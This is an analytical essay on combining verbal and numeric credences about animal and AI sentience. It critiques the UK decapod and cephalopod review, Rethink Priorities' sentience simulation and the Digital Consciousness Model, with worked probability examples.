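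The loss is smaller if the credences are scattered across the bucket. Five indicators at 0.99 and five at 0.76 give 0.24, close to the 0.26 that the midpoint gives. The errors add up when the credences all lie at the same end, which is quite possible for an animal as closely studied as the fruit fly. Independence is also a strong assumption. If the ten indicators always occurred together, the chance of having all ten would equal the chance of having any particular one, somewhere between 0.76 and 0.99. And if no indicator is essential and each only adds some evidence, the result depends much less on the exact credences.

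But the example also shows that numbers can be falsely precise. Suppose a rater writes 0.99 in all ten cells but is right only 95% of the time when claiming that confidence. The true chance of having all ten is then about 0.60, not 0.90. Detecting the error takes a lot of data. A rater who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes over 20 checked cells, which would make the 0.99 look justified. Over 100 cells, the chance falls to 0.6%. Few raters of sentience indicators will ever have 100 cells checked, so we usually can't tell 0.99 from 0.95, even though the result depends heavily on the difference.

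A long list of essential indicators is therefore hard to use with either scale. Rating each one "likely yes" leaves the combined probability anywhere between 0.06 and 1, while rating each one 0.99 gives a definite answer that nobody can vouch for. But readers can replace 0.99 with 0.95 and see how much the answer changes, which they can't do with a label because it doesn't give them a value to vary.

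### Ranges and imprecise credences

As a compromise, raters can choose the range that goes with each label. Budescu recommends that IPCC authors keep the standard words but narrow the numbers whenever the evidence allows. One finding might then be "likely (65–75%)" while another keeps the full default range. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges beside "very likely" gave the phrase a spread of 11 points, compared with 23 for people who saw the official range. In a sentience table, "likely yes (95–100%)" and "likely yes (75–85%)" would keep the familiar label and remove most of the ambiguity in the example of the ten indicators.

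Ranges widen quickly when combined. If a rater gives each of ten independent indicators a credence of 0.85–0.95, the chance that all ten are present is between 0.20 and 0.60. That range reflects the rater's uncertainty but is not very informative. Ranges also have exact endpoints, and a rater who can't say why a credence should be 0.70 and not 0.72 may be no better able to say why a range should stop at 0.70.

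Some philosophers think a range can fully describe a belief, rather than roughly report a more exact one. On this view, a person can have an imprecise credence, usually represented by a set of probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* explains that the idea gained support because a single probability represents agnosticism poorly. For example, a rater who knows nothing about whether spiders can use tools might have an imprecise credence of 0.1 to 0.9 instead of exactly 0.5.

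Adam Elga objects that such a person can throw away money. Suppose a rater's credence that opioids dull a crayfish's reaction to harm is imprecise, running from 0.2 to 0.8. Somebody offers two bets, one straight after the other, and the rater knows that both are coming:

- Bet 1 pays $15 if opioids don't work on crayfish and costs $10 if they do.
- Bet 2 pays $15 if opioids do work and costs $10 if they don't.

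Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single credence will want at least one of the bets, since Bet 1 has a positive expected value at any credence below 0.6 and Bet 2 at any credence above 0.4. For the rater with the range, each bet has an expected value somewhere between a loss of $5 and a gain of $10, so it seems rationally permissible to refuse Bet 1 and then Bet 2. But refusing both is worse than accepting both, whatever is true of crayfish. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no plausible account of imprecise credences rules out refusing both, and concludes that perfectly rational people have exact credences.

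In reply, Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends the cautious rule of picking the option whose worst expected result is best. A rater who thinks ahead can use this rule to avoid the trap. If the rater has taken Bet 1, adding Bet 2 guarantees $5, while stopping there has a worst expected result of −$5, so the rater adds Bet 2. If the rater has refused Bet 1, the rule leads them to refuse Bet 2 as well and end with nothing. Foreseeing this, the rater takes Bet 1 and then Bet 2. However, the rule is very cautious in other cases, since the same rater would turn down either bet if it were offered alone. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues instead that Elga's argument fails if we treat an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness, like the lack of a sharp boundary between short and tall.

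The dispute matters less for a table of indicators than for the people who act on it. Elga's argument concerns choices, and a rater who enters 0.2–0.8 in a cell isn't choosing anything. A government deciding whether to regulate crayfish farming may need to settle on one number or a cautious rule, and it can do so more sensibly if it knows how wide the rater's range was.

In a comment on Waldhorn and colleagues' estimates in the 2019 opinion piece, a reader suggested recording both a probability and how settled it is by asking each researcher what probability they expected to hold after, say, 1,000 more hours of research. Three people might all say 45% today. One has nearly finished their research and expects to end up between 42% and 47%, another expects to move a long way but can't say in which direction, and the third has so little to go on that almost any figure seems possible. All three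 should accept the same bets now, which answers Elga's objection, and the range each expects shows how much they have left to learn.

This gives the range a definite meaning. Davis's ranges lacked one, because Davis described them only as a guide to a subjective impression. It also suits single indicators better than it suits sentience. A rater with a credence of 0.5 that opioids work on crayfish can expect one good experiment to move that credence close to 0 or 1. But if a rater has read the studies on chatbot preferences and is at 0.5 only because they are unsure what counts as a preference, they should expect to still be near 0.5 after another 1,000 hours.

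## How verbal ratings are combined

The 2019 table leaves readers to judge from 53 separate ratings whether crayfish are sentient. A government drafting a law or a charity comparing farmed species needs a shorter summary. Two later projects combined verbal ratings into a single verdict for each kind of animal. A review for the UK government counted how many criteria each group met, and Rethink Priorities turned its labels into numbers and ran a simulation.

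### Eight criteria and a count

The UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006 covered no invertebrates when it was passed, but it lets ministers add animals if scientific evidence shows that they can suffer. To help ministers decide, the environment department commissioned a review of cephalopods and decapods. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and rated ten groups of animals on eight criteria:

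1. Nociceptors
2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses
3. Nerve pathways that connect the nociceptors to those regions
4. Responses to harm that change with painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own chemical messengers
5. Trade-offs in which the animal weighs a threat against a reward
6. Flexible protection of an injured spot, such as guarding or rubbing a wound
7. Learning to associate harm with a neutral event, or learning new ways to avoid harm
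8. Valuing a painkiller when injured, for instance by learning to prefer the place where it is available

For each criterion, they chose a confidence level: very high, high, medium, low, very low or none. They then counted the criteria that a group satisfies with high or very high confidence, and graded the total:

| Criteria satisfied | Grade | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong evidence of sentience | Protection clearly merited |
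| 5–6 | Strong evidence | Treat as sentient in welfare law |
| 3–4 | Substantial evidence | Inclusion in the law may be reasonable |
| 2 | Some evidence | Don't rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely | Depends on whether the other criteria are untested or shown to be absent |

Octopuses meet seven criteria, and true crabs meet five. Crayfish, which share a group with clawed lobsters, meet three.

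Birch and colleagues have high confidence that crayfish have nociceptors, although the direct evidence is weak. The neurons that respond to hot water in crayfish antennae might also respond to mild warmth, which would make them ordinary temperature sensors. Their confidence comes mostly from the facts that insects have nociceptors and that crayfish produce several of the proteins that detect harmful stimuli in other animals. One of these is the crayfish version of "painless", a protein that fruit flies need in order to avoid harmful heat.

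Confidence is very high for the second criterion because the accessory lobe of the crayfish brain combines smell, touch and vision. It is low for the third because nobody has traced the pathway from the nociceptors to this lobe. It is very high for the fourth because of the maze experiments with serotonin and chlordiazepoxide. Birch and colleagues point to their large samples, of 267 crayfish in the first study and 130 in the follow-up.

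The same maze experiments do not satisfy the fifth criterion, because they show that a stressed crayfish tolerates light less than a calm one, but not that it weighs the light against a reward. The remaining ratings are low for protecting wounds, medium for learning and very low for valuing painkillers. Three criteria therefore count, so the evidence for crayfish is rated "substantial".

The count depends heavily on the boundary between medium and high confidence. If Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence about nociceptors, the count would fall to two and the grade to "some evidence". If they raised the rating for learning to high, the count would rise to four and the grade would stay the same. Lowering the rating for brain regions from very high to high would change neither the count nor the grade.

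### What the confidence levels measure

A confidence level covers both how much evidence there is and how reliable it is, which makes it closer to the IPCC's confidence scale than to a credence. Birch and colleagues stress that low confidence means the evidence is thin or poor, not that the animal probably fails the criterion.

At the top two levels, though, a rating also implies a credence. They reserve "very high" for cases that leave no room for reasonable doubt, and use "high" when they are convinced but some doubt remains. So they believe, on good evidence, that the animal meets any criterion that counts towards the total, but a criterion that doesn't count could have any credence.

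Medium ratings add nothing to the count, which makes the rule cautious in a way readers could easily miss. Suppose an animal had a medium rating on all eight criteria, and each medium rating meant a credence of 0.7. We should then expect the animal to meet 5.6 of the eight criteria, but its count would be zero and its grade "unknown or unlikely". An animal with high ratings on three criteria and no research on the other five would get "substantial evidence".

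Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb, and they did not always follow it. Caridean shrimps, the group that includes many common prawns, satisfy only two criteria with high or very high confidence. Under the scheme's cut-offs, that counts as "some evidence", but the review's overall findings list these shrimps among the groups with substantial evidence. Birch and colleagues don't explain the higher grade, so it could be a mistake or a deliberate judgement.

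Birch and colleagues also went beyond the count in their policy advice, recommending that the law treat all decapods and cephalopods as sentient even though penaeid shrimps, the main farmed kind, satisfy only one criterion. They argued that a law covering crabs but not shrimps would confuse people and reflect which animals scientists happen to have studied. Vertebrate law already generalises in this way, since much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats. The government amended its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to include decapods.

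### What the critics said about counting

The journal *Animal Sentience* published a version of the framework with commentaries by other researchers. The five people who wrote the review answered several objections to the count in their reply, *Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues 2022).

Elizabeth Irvine argued that the nematode worm *C. elegans* satisfies three criteria, which would earn it a grade of substantial evidence of sentience. She thought this grade implausible because the worm fails other criteria. Kristin Andrews agreed that the worm satisfies three criteria but concluded that nematodes may well be sentient. Crump and colleagues replied that the grades are defaults, and that anyone who departs from one should give a reason. Irvine's point about the failed criteria would be such a reason.

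That is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but it depends on readers taking failed tests into account themselves, because the rule counts only successes. For an animal that has failed many tests, their judgement may matter more than the count.

Other critics complained that the criteria overlap. Crump and colleagues accept this, and say that overlap is harder to avoid in a longer list. They still prefer a long list because nobody agrees which few indicators are best, and because a poorly studied animal is more likely to have been tested on at least some of the criteria if the list is long.

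The overlap between the first three criteria is especially awkward. An animal can't have pathways from its nociceptors to its integrative brain regions unless it has both, so anyone with high confidence in the third criterion must also have high confidence in the first two. The animal then reaches "substantial evidence" on anatomy alone. Squid and cuttlefish satisfy four criteria, which are these three plus learning. Crabs satisfy five without the third, so the one-criterion difference may understate how much stronger the evidence for crabs is.

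Two commentaries suggested giving the criteria numerical weights. Birch and colleagues had already said that the criteria differ in importance. They regard evidence that an animal values a painkiller as compelling on its own, but think that nociceptors could only be a small part of a case for sentience. They still count all the criteria equally, because any exact weights would be partly arbitrary. Crump and colleagues add that their critics disagree about which criterion is strongest. Some favour the organisation of the nervous system, and others favour learning or the desire for painkillers.

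Equal weights are also a choice, and by the reviewers' own account the wrong one. The weights could instead come from a structured process. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* proposes that a panel of experts weight each proxy by its value as evidence, through rounds of structured discussion, and that reviewers score the quality of the evidence separately. A panel would not remove the disagreement that Crump and colleagues describe, but it would record it.

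Marian Dawkins objected that the criteria are uncertain signs of sentience, so even an animal that met all eight might feel nothing. Crump and colleagues agree, and claim only that the criteria can raise or lower the probability of sentience, and that an animal that feels nothing is less likely to meet many of them than a few. They don't give a probability for an animal that meets three criteria or seven, so "substantial evidence" can't be compared with a figure such as Hurford's 30% for fruit flies.

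### Arithmetic on ordered labels

One way to combine verbal ratings into a single figure is to give each label a number and add the numbers. The general objection is that ordered labels show which of two ratings is higher, but not by how much. Any set of numbers that rises in the same order fits the labels equally well, and different sets can produce different rankings of the same animals.

Suppose that animal X has "lean yes" for both of two indicators, and animal Y has "likely yes" for one and "lean no" for the other. Here are their totals under three ways of numbering the labels from "likely no" up to "likely yes":

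| Numbers for the four labels | Animal X | Animal Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 7 |

The animals tie, then Y scores higher, then X scores higher, although no label changes. The "sentience score" that a reader proposed for the 2019 table would have this problem.

Counting the criteria rated at least "high" avoids part of the problem of assigning numbers to verbal levels, because whether a rating reaches "high" depends only on the order of the levels. But the count still gives every criterion equal weight.

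The Rethink Priorities labels are easier to defend, because each stands for a range of probabilities. Adding a rater's credences gives the expected number of indicators present, even if the indicators tend to occur together. Credences of 0.6 and 0.7, for example, give an expected number of 1.3. But a label doesn't specify where in its range the credence lies. Animal X's two credences add up to somewhere between 1.0 and 1.5, and so do animal Y's, so the labels alone don't determine which animal ranks higher.

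The objection applies fully to the confidence levels in the UK review, which have no probabilities attached. Giving "low" a value of 0.2 would turn a judgement that the evidence is poor into a claim that the animal probably lacks the trait.

### Turning labels into random draws

Rethink Priorities needed probabilities of sentience for its welfare range project, so that it could reduce the estimate for each species according to the chance that the species feels nothing. Laura Duffy, who built the simulation, describes it in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. It covers 18 kinds of organism and runs 10,000 times for each. For a single run, the computer does the following:

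1. For each indicator, it picks a probability at random from the label's range, with every value equally likely. For "likely yes" that might be 0.81.
2. It then makes a present-or-absent draw with that probability.
3. It adds up the indicators that came out as present. Those that the team was highly confident matter for sentience, which it calls high-value proxies, count five times as much as the rest.
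4. It repeats these steps for the column of what humans can do unconsciously, and compares the two totals.

An indicator labelled "unknown" counts as absent, but one labelled "lean no" or "likely no" keeps its chance of being present. Duffy made this choice because the team didn't want to discount such indicators entirely, and notes that it tends to raise the welfare ranges.

A "likely no" adds 0.125 to the total on average and a "likely yes" adds 0.875, so 21 indicators that an animal almost certainly lacks add as much as three that it almost certainly has. Because high-value indicators have five times the weight, one labelled "likely no" adds 5 × 0.125 = 0.625 on average, as much as an ordinary indicator labelled "lean yes".

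### Why the width of the range has no effect

Drawing a probability from a label's range before deciding whether an indicator is present gives the same results as using the average of the range every time, so the extra step does not capture the label's vagueness. For "lean yes", one run might draw 0.52 and the next 0.73, but each run produces only a "present" or an "absent". Over many runs, the indicator is present in about 62.5% of them, which matches the range's average of 0.625.

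Ranges of 0.60 to 0.65 and 0.25 to 1 would also give the same results, since they have the same midpoint. The simulation therefore can't distinguish a rater who is sure that the credence is about 0.62 from one who has almost no idea. The two random steps could be replaced with one, and the table's four labels with the numbers 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

For an animal with ten "lean yes" ratings, the number of indicators present has these properties:

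- Mean: 10 × 0.625 = 6.25
- Standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean): √(10 × 0.625 × 0.375) = 1.53

This assumes that the computer draws a new probability for each indicator, so a high draw for one tends to cancel out a low draw for another. A real rater's errors may not cancel. For example, the reviewer who was stricter with pigs than another reviewer was with honey bees might have been strict about everything, and then the true credences would all be towards the same end of their ranges.

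To represent this, the computer could draw one probability per run and use it for all ten indicators. The mean would still be 6.25, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) would be the sum of 2.29 from the present-or-absent draws and 0.52 from the shared leniency. That gives a standard deviation of √2.81, or 1.68, which is only slightly larger than with separate draws. With fifty indicators, the standard deviation would be 3.4 for separate draws and 4.9 for a shared one, because a shared error, unlike separate errors, doesn't average out as the list grows. The width of the range affects the standard deviation only when the draw is shared.

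### Comparing the total with unconscious humans

A total of 6.25 is meaningful only by comparison. Duffy compares it with the total for the human column, because a trait that people can show unconsciously is weak evidence of sentience.

The calculation imitates Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on how well the evidence fits the hypothesis. Here the factor comes from the ratio of the two totals. The probability of sentience rises if the animal's total is larger than the unconscious human one, falls if it is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. Duffy then dampens the change with an exponent of 1/4. The published figures fit this rule closely:

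new probability = prior × (animal's total / unconscious human total)^(1/4)

The low, middle and high estimates for crayfish, for example, all rise by about 5%, from 0.078 to 0.082, from 0.311 to 0.327 and from 0.862 to 0.91. A 5% rise after damping implies that the crayfish total was about 1.2 times the unconscious human total, since 1.05 to the fourth power is about 1.2.

The rule multiplies the probability itself, whereas a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. The result can therefore exceed 1 when the prior is high. For example, raising a prior of 0.97 by 5% gives about 1.02, so the calculation needs a ceiling. The high estimates for pigs, cows, chickens and octopuses are all exactly 0.99, which suggests that this is the ceiling.

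Duffy accepts that the analogy with Bayes' theorem is imperfect, because nobody knows how many indicators to expect in a sentient animal. Duffy also calls the exponent "somewhat arbitrary" and says 1/2 or 1/6 would be equally justified. The choice hardly matters for crayfish, whose median would be about 0.34 with an exponent of 1/2 and 0.32 with 1/6. It matters more for spiders, whose total is less than half that of an unconscious human. Their median would be about 0.17 with 1/2 and 0.22 with 1/6, compared with the published 0.21.

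With an exponent this small, whatever its exact value, the evidence has little effect. If an animal certainly has every indicator on the list, and humans can do half of them unconsciously, the ratio is 2. Its fourth root is 1.19, which would raise a prior of 0.31 only to 0.37.

A deeper weakness is that the ratio compares only the number of indicators, not which ones they are. Suppose humans can do five of ten things unconsciously. A crab does only those five, and a bird does only the other five, which humans never do without experience. Each animal has five indicators, so both ratios are 1 and neither probability changes. Yet by the reasoning behind the comparison, the bird's five are much better evidence of sentience. To distinguish the two animals, the simulation would have to compare each with unconscious humans one indicator at a time.

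The fivefold weight does not affect the final figures. Duffy ran five versions with different sets of indicators and chose the one with only the high-value indicators. These all have the same weight, so multiplying both totals by five should leave the ratio unchanged.

### Where the probabilities come from

The priors come from the 2019 opinion piece and weight Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford equally. Waldhorn had given ordered categories instead of numbers, so Duffy assigned each category a range, from 0–0.1 for "very probably no" to 0.9–1 for "very probably yes". The ranges differ in width, in keeping with Waldhorn's warning that the steps might be unequal, but Duffy chose the widths.

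For some animals, this conversion determines almost all of the average prior. Waldhorn's "possibly no" for sea hares became 0.35–0.5, while Hurford gave 5% and Davis no more than 5%. Nearly nine-tenths of the average prior of 0.16 for sea hares comes from Waldhorn's category. For *C. elegans*, "probably no" became 0.1–0.35, while the other two gave estimates below 1% and 2%, so Waldhorn's category accounts for almost all of the average prior of 0.078. A reader who took "probably no" to mean 3% would get an average prior of about 0.015.

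These are some of the resulting probabilities of sentience, with the priors they started from:

| Animal | Average prior | Average after the simulation | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.737–0.99 |
| Octopuses | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.439–0.99 |
| Bees | 0.45 | 0.466 | 0.038–0.905 |
| Crayfish | 0.434 | 0.453 | 0.082–0.91 |
| Ants | 0.334 | 0.30 | 0.032–0.58 |
| Sea hares | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.002–0.384 |
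| *C. elegans* | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0–0.268 |

The labels raised the estimates for bees and crayfish by about 0.02. Bees end up 0.166 ahead of ants, but 0.116 of that gap was already in the prior. The range for crayfish was also almost as wide in the prior, where it reflects how far apart the three people's views were, so its width has little to do with doubts about crayfish indicators.

The small effect of the labels is partly a good thing, because the simulation counts much of the evidence twice. Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford gave their estimates after months of work on the 2019 table. For fruit flies, the simulation starts from Hurford's 30%, which the project had already raised from 10%, and then updates on labels from an extended version of the same table. It should have started from 10% or left out the labels.

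Five species had no estimates from 2019, so Duffy used priors from animals judged to be similar, including cows for pigs, fruit flies for black soldier flies, and crabs for carp and salmon. Because the labels changed the crab priors so little, the simulation gives carp and crayfish the same average probability of sentience, 0.453. Rethink Priorities, however, sees no good argument for a credence below 0.3 that carp are sentient, while it sets a floor of only 0.01 for crayfish and the project's other invertebrates.

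## How numeric credences are combined

Duffy's simulation for Rethink Priorities uses only the number of indicators an animal has. The Digital Consciousness Model also accounts for which indicators are present, because each has its own evidential weight. Choosing the weights is the hard part, and Shiller and colleagues used verbal labels to do it.

### From indicators to stances

The model has three main layers. The bottom layer contains the 206 indicators. The middle layer contains 20 features, which are general properties such as intelligence or biological similarity, and 70 subfeatures lie between the features and the indicators. The top layer is one yes-or-no variable for whether the system is conscious.

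Theories differ on which features matter, so Shiller and colleagues built a version of the model for each of 13 stances. Some stances are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory. Others are looser views, such as the idea that a system is probably conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person. The links between indicators and features start out the same in every version, and only the links between features and consciousness differ.

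The model starts with a prior probability of one in six that a system is conscious, which implies how likely the system is to have each feature, and so each indicator. It then takes the list of present and absent indicators that the computer has drawn from the experts' credences, and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the features and then of consciousness. For example, being made of carbon makes biological similarity more likely. This raises the probability of consciousness on the biological analogy stance, which treats resemblance to living organisms as evidence of consciousness, but doesn't change it on the global workspace stance, which doesn't list biological similarity as relevant.

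Subfeatures stop many similar indicators from dominating the result. Shiller and colleagues give the example of 20 tests of a system's grammar and two of its grasp of meaning. If all 22 fed directly into language ability, the grammar tests would determine the outcome. If each skill has its own subfeature, passing all 20 grammar tests can at most make the grammar subfeature certain.

### Evidential weight in words

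Each link has a rating on two nine-point verbal scales, one for demandingness and one for support. Support is how much more common a feature is in conscious systems than in others. Each label stands for a number: 1.5 for "weak", 3 for "moderate", 8 for "strong" and 50 for "overwhelming", with matching values for evidence that points the other way.

For a feature with strong support that is also strongly demanding, the conversion goes like this:

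1. "Strongly demanding" means that the odds of a non-conscious system having the feature are 1 to 8, or about 11%.
2. "Strong support" multiplies those odds by 8. Because the feature is strongly demanding, the model multiplies them by a further 3. The odds for a conscious system are therefore 3 to 1, or 75%.
3. Finding the feature multiplies the odds of consciousness by 0.75 / 0.11, or about 6.7. Its absence multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.89, or about 0.3.

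The extra factor of 3 comes from an intuition that supportive evidence should count for more when a feature is demanding. Without it, the 6.7 would be 4.5. These are some of the resulting likelihood ratios:

| Support and demandingness | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming, overwhelmingly demanding | 45 | 0.1 |
| Strong, strongly demanding | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Moderate, moderately demanding | 2.4 | 0.55 |
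| Weak, weakly demanding | 1.2 | 0.88 |

A single rating can determine a stance's result. The biological analogy stance gives biological similarity the top rating on both scales. If that feature were certainly absent, this alone would lower the probability of consciousness from one in six to about one in fifty, which is the model's figure for the 2024 chatbots on this stance.

Shiller and colleagues are unsure of the weights, so they put a distribution around each probability rather than fixing it. This has no effect when the model rates one system at a time, because the calculation uses each link once and only each distribution's average matters. Similarly, only the midpoint of a label's range mattered in Duffy's simulation. The distributions would matter if the model rated many similar systems together and learned from them.

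Shiller and colleagues tested whether nine categories were too many by merging them into five and rerunning 11 of the stances. "Overwhelming" became "strong", and "moderate" became "weak". The order of the four systems stayed much the same and the evidence pointed the same way, but the results were milder. On the global workspace stance, the figure for humans fell from about 0.80 to about 0.4, and the figure for chickens fell from about 0.57 to about 0.3. They take this as evidence that their results are not artefacts of over-precise categories, but accept that the shorter scale handles extreme cases badly.

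The test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of categories, because each merged category took the weaker of its two values, which almost guaranteed milder results. For instance, the global workspace stance has three features that have strong support and are moderately demanding. Under the model's conversion rules, finding all three multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 33 on the long scale but only about 9 on the short one. Giving each merged category a value between the two old ones might have changed the results much less. The test does show that the size of an update depends heavily on the numbers assigned to the verbal labels.

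### One indicator from start to finish

A model with a single indicator can convert an expert's credence into a probability of consciousness. Suppose the prior probability of consciousness is one in six, and 80% of conscious systems and 20% of non-conscious systems have the indicator.

- If it is present, the odds are 1/5 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/5, a probability of 0.444.
- If it is absent, the odds are 1/5 × 0.2/0.8 = 1/20, a probability of 0.048.

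If an expert's credence is 0.5, the indicator is present in half of the draws, so the average result is 0.246. A credence of 0.375, the midpoint of "lean no", gives 0.196. Both results are above the prior of 0.167, even though an expert at 0.375 thinks the system probably lacks the indicator.

This happens because the model gives the indicator a probability of (1/6 × 0.8) + (5/6 × 0.2) = 0.3 before the expert's credence is included. A credence above 0.3 therefore raises the probability of consciousness, even if it is below 0.5, and a credence below 0.3 lowers it.

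The credence above which a feature raises the probability of consciousness depends on the weights. For a feature with strong support that is strongly demanding, the model's prior probability that the system has the feature is about 0.22, so a credence of 0.5 would raise the probability of consciousness from 0.167 to 0.31. If the feature is instead strongly undemanding, meaning that nearly every system has it, the prior is about 0.90, and a credence of 0.5 would lower the probability of consciousness to 0.10.

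Raising the probability in response to a credence of 0.5 is reasonable if the expert has studied the system and found the evidence balanced. It is much less reasonable if the expert answers 0.5 to mean "no idea". The effect grows with the number of indicators. With ten independent indicators like the one in the example, an expert who has no idea and answers 0.5 to all of them raises the probability from 0.167 to 0.37 without providing any information.

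### Two ways to read an expert's number

Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages the results for "present" and "absent" in proportion to a credence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different method, which treats the credence as the strength of new evidence and combines it with the model's prior probabilities. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares the two methods using a medical test that somebody reads in the dark.

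In this example, 1% of people have the disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The person reading the test is 80% sure that the result is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease and Pearl's method gives 3%. Jeffrey's rule uses the 80% as the new probability that the test is positive. Pearl's method also takes into account that only about 6% of results are positive, so an unclear result that looks positive is probably negative.

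Jacobs points out that each method has its own way of learning nothing. Jeffrey's rule leaves the prior alone when the credence equals what the model already predicted. Pearl's method leaves it alone when the evidence is equally likely either way, which here means an answer of 0.5. In the one-indicator model, the two methods give these probabilities of consciousness:

| Expert's number | Jeffrey's rule | Pearl's method |
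|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| 0.375 | 0.196 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.363 |

So "lean no" counts as evidence for consciousness under one method and against it under the other. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports experiments in which misinterpreting uncertain evidence led to very different results.

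The right method depends on what the expert meant. In the Digital Consciousness Model's survey, experts give their credence that the system has the indicator. That sounds like a final opinion after weighing everything, which suits Jeffrey's rule. But if the expert is only reporting how one experiment looked, Pearl's method is better, because nobody has yet taken into account how common the indicator is. An expert on chatbots who has never thought about how many non-conscious systems would pass a test may well be giving this second kind of answer.

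Applying Jeffrey's rule to one uncertain observation after another can also give different answers depending on the order. Shiller and colleagues avoid this by drawing a complete list of indicators before the model updates on any of them.

They decided against treating the expert's report as evidence about the indicator, an approach that fits Pearl's method. The sceptic described earlier says "no" 95% of the time when a system has the indicator and 99% of the time when it doesn't. In the one-indicator model, accepting the sceptic's "no" as fact lowers the probability of consciousness from 0.167 to 0.048. Treating it as a report the sceptic would probably make either way lowers the probability only to 0.163.

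### Results for four systems

Starting every system at one in six, the model gives these results:

| System | Range across stances | Median, stances weighted equally | Median, weighted by plausibility | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60–0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.20–0.82 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 2024 chatbots | 0.02–0.57 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.03 at most | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

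Each likelihood ratio is the odds after the evidence divided by the odds before it. Shiller and colleagues list a ratio of 0.05 for ELIZA, but a fall in probability from one in six to 0.006 implies about 0.03, which is the value in the table.

The evidence raised the probability of consciousness for humans and chickens on every stance and lowered it for ELIZA on every stance. For the chatbots, it raised the probability on four stances and lowered it on the other nine. The four were cognitive complexity, the person-like stance, simple valence (which looks for signs that a system treats things as good or bad) and the pure version of recurrent processing theory. Chickens scored higher than the chatbots on every stance except cognitive complexity and the person-like stance.

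Shiller and colleagues explain that the model estimates how likely consciousness would be in an unfamiliar species if all we knew was its list of indicators. The estimate excludes the evidence of our own experience, so the model can give humans a probability of only 0.85 even though we know that we are conscious. A low human result can also mean that a stance lacks good indicators, or that the stance itself is wrong.

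The 0.08 for the chatbots also needs care, because it is the median of the runs from all the stances together. The average of the stances' results must be higher. Four of the 13 stances gave medians above one in six, one of them 0.57, and none of the others was below 0.02, so their plain average must be at least 0.096. When several theories each give a probability, the overall probability is their weighted average, which takes into account how well the chatbots do on a minority of theories. The median can leave this out.

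The plausibility weights barely change any result, largely because averaging flattened them. Thirteen experts rated the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10. Three gave biological analogy a 9 and two gave it a 0. After averaging, each stance has between 3% and about 11% of the total weight. The choice of stance still matters, even though the columns in the table are nearly identical. The 2024 chatbots would get 0.57 from someone who fully accepted cognitive complexity and 0.02 from someone who fully accepted biological analogy.

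### How much depends on the prior

Shiller and colleagues say it would be a mistake to conclude that chatbots have an 8% chance of being conscious, because that figure depends on a prior they don't defend. If the ratio of 0.43 is taken at face value, a prior of 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.30, a prior of 0.9 gives about 0.79, and a prior of 0.01 gives about 0.004. The researchers put more trust in the direction of each update and in the ranking of the four systems. Apart from one stance, both held for average priors from 0.1 to 0.9.

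Even the likelihood ratio depends on the prior once the model has combined the stances. For humans, a prior of one in six gives a posterior of 0.85, a ratio of 28, while a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.95, a ratio of 19. A single application of Bayes' theorem would give the same ratio both times, but the model applies the theorem within each stance and then combines the answers using weights that don't change with the evidence.

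In an extreme case, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 under one stance and 0.1 under another, and the two stances have equal weight.

| Prior | Result on each stance | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 0.667 and 0.020 | 0.343 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 and 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 and 0.474 | 0.731 |

The same evidence raises the probability of consciousness when the prior is low, leaves it unchanged when the prior is 0.5, and lowers it when the prior is high. The method therefore does not guarantee the stable directions that Shiller and colleagues found in their tests.

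The one exception was the pure recurrent processing stance, which Shiller and colleagues attributed to the strength of the model's prior of 0.5. But for a single system, the calculation uses only the average of the prior, so a weak and a strong prior that both average 0.5 should give the same answer. Random variation between simulations is a likelier cause, especially for a stance on which the evidence is nearly neutral.

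### Independent indicators

The model assumes that the indicators of a subfeature are independent once we know whether the subfeature is present, and it makes the same assumption at higher levels. Related indicators violate this assumption. If two indicators with a likelihood ratio of 4 always occur together, the second adds no evidence, and finding both should raise the probability from 0.167 to 0.444. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 16 and gives 0.762. Shiller and colleagues compare this to Wittgenstein's example of someone who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it.

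The subfeatures limit this double counting, because related indicators can at most produce certainty about the subfeature they share. They don't eliminate it, since subfeatures and features can overlap too. Drawing each indicator separately has the opposite effect, making results less extreme, and Shiller and colleagues don't estimate which error is larger.

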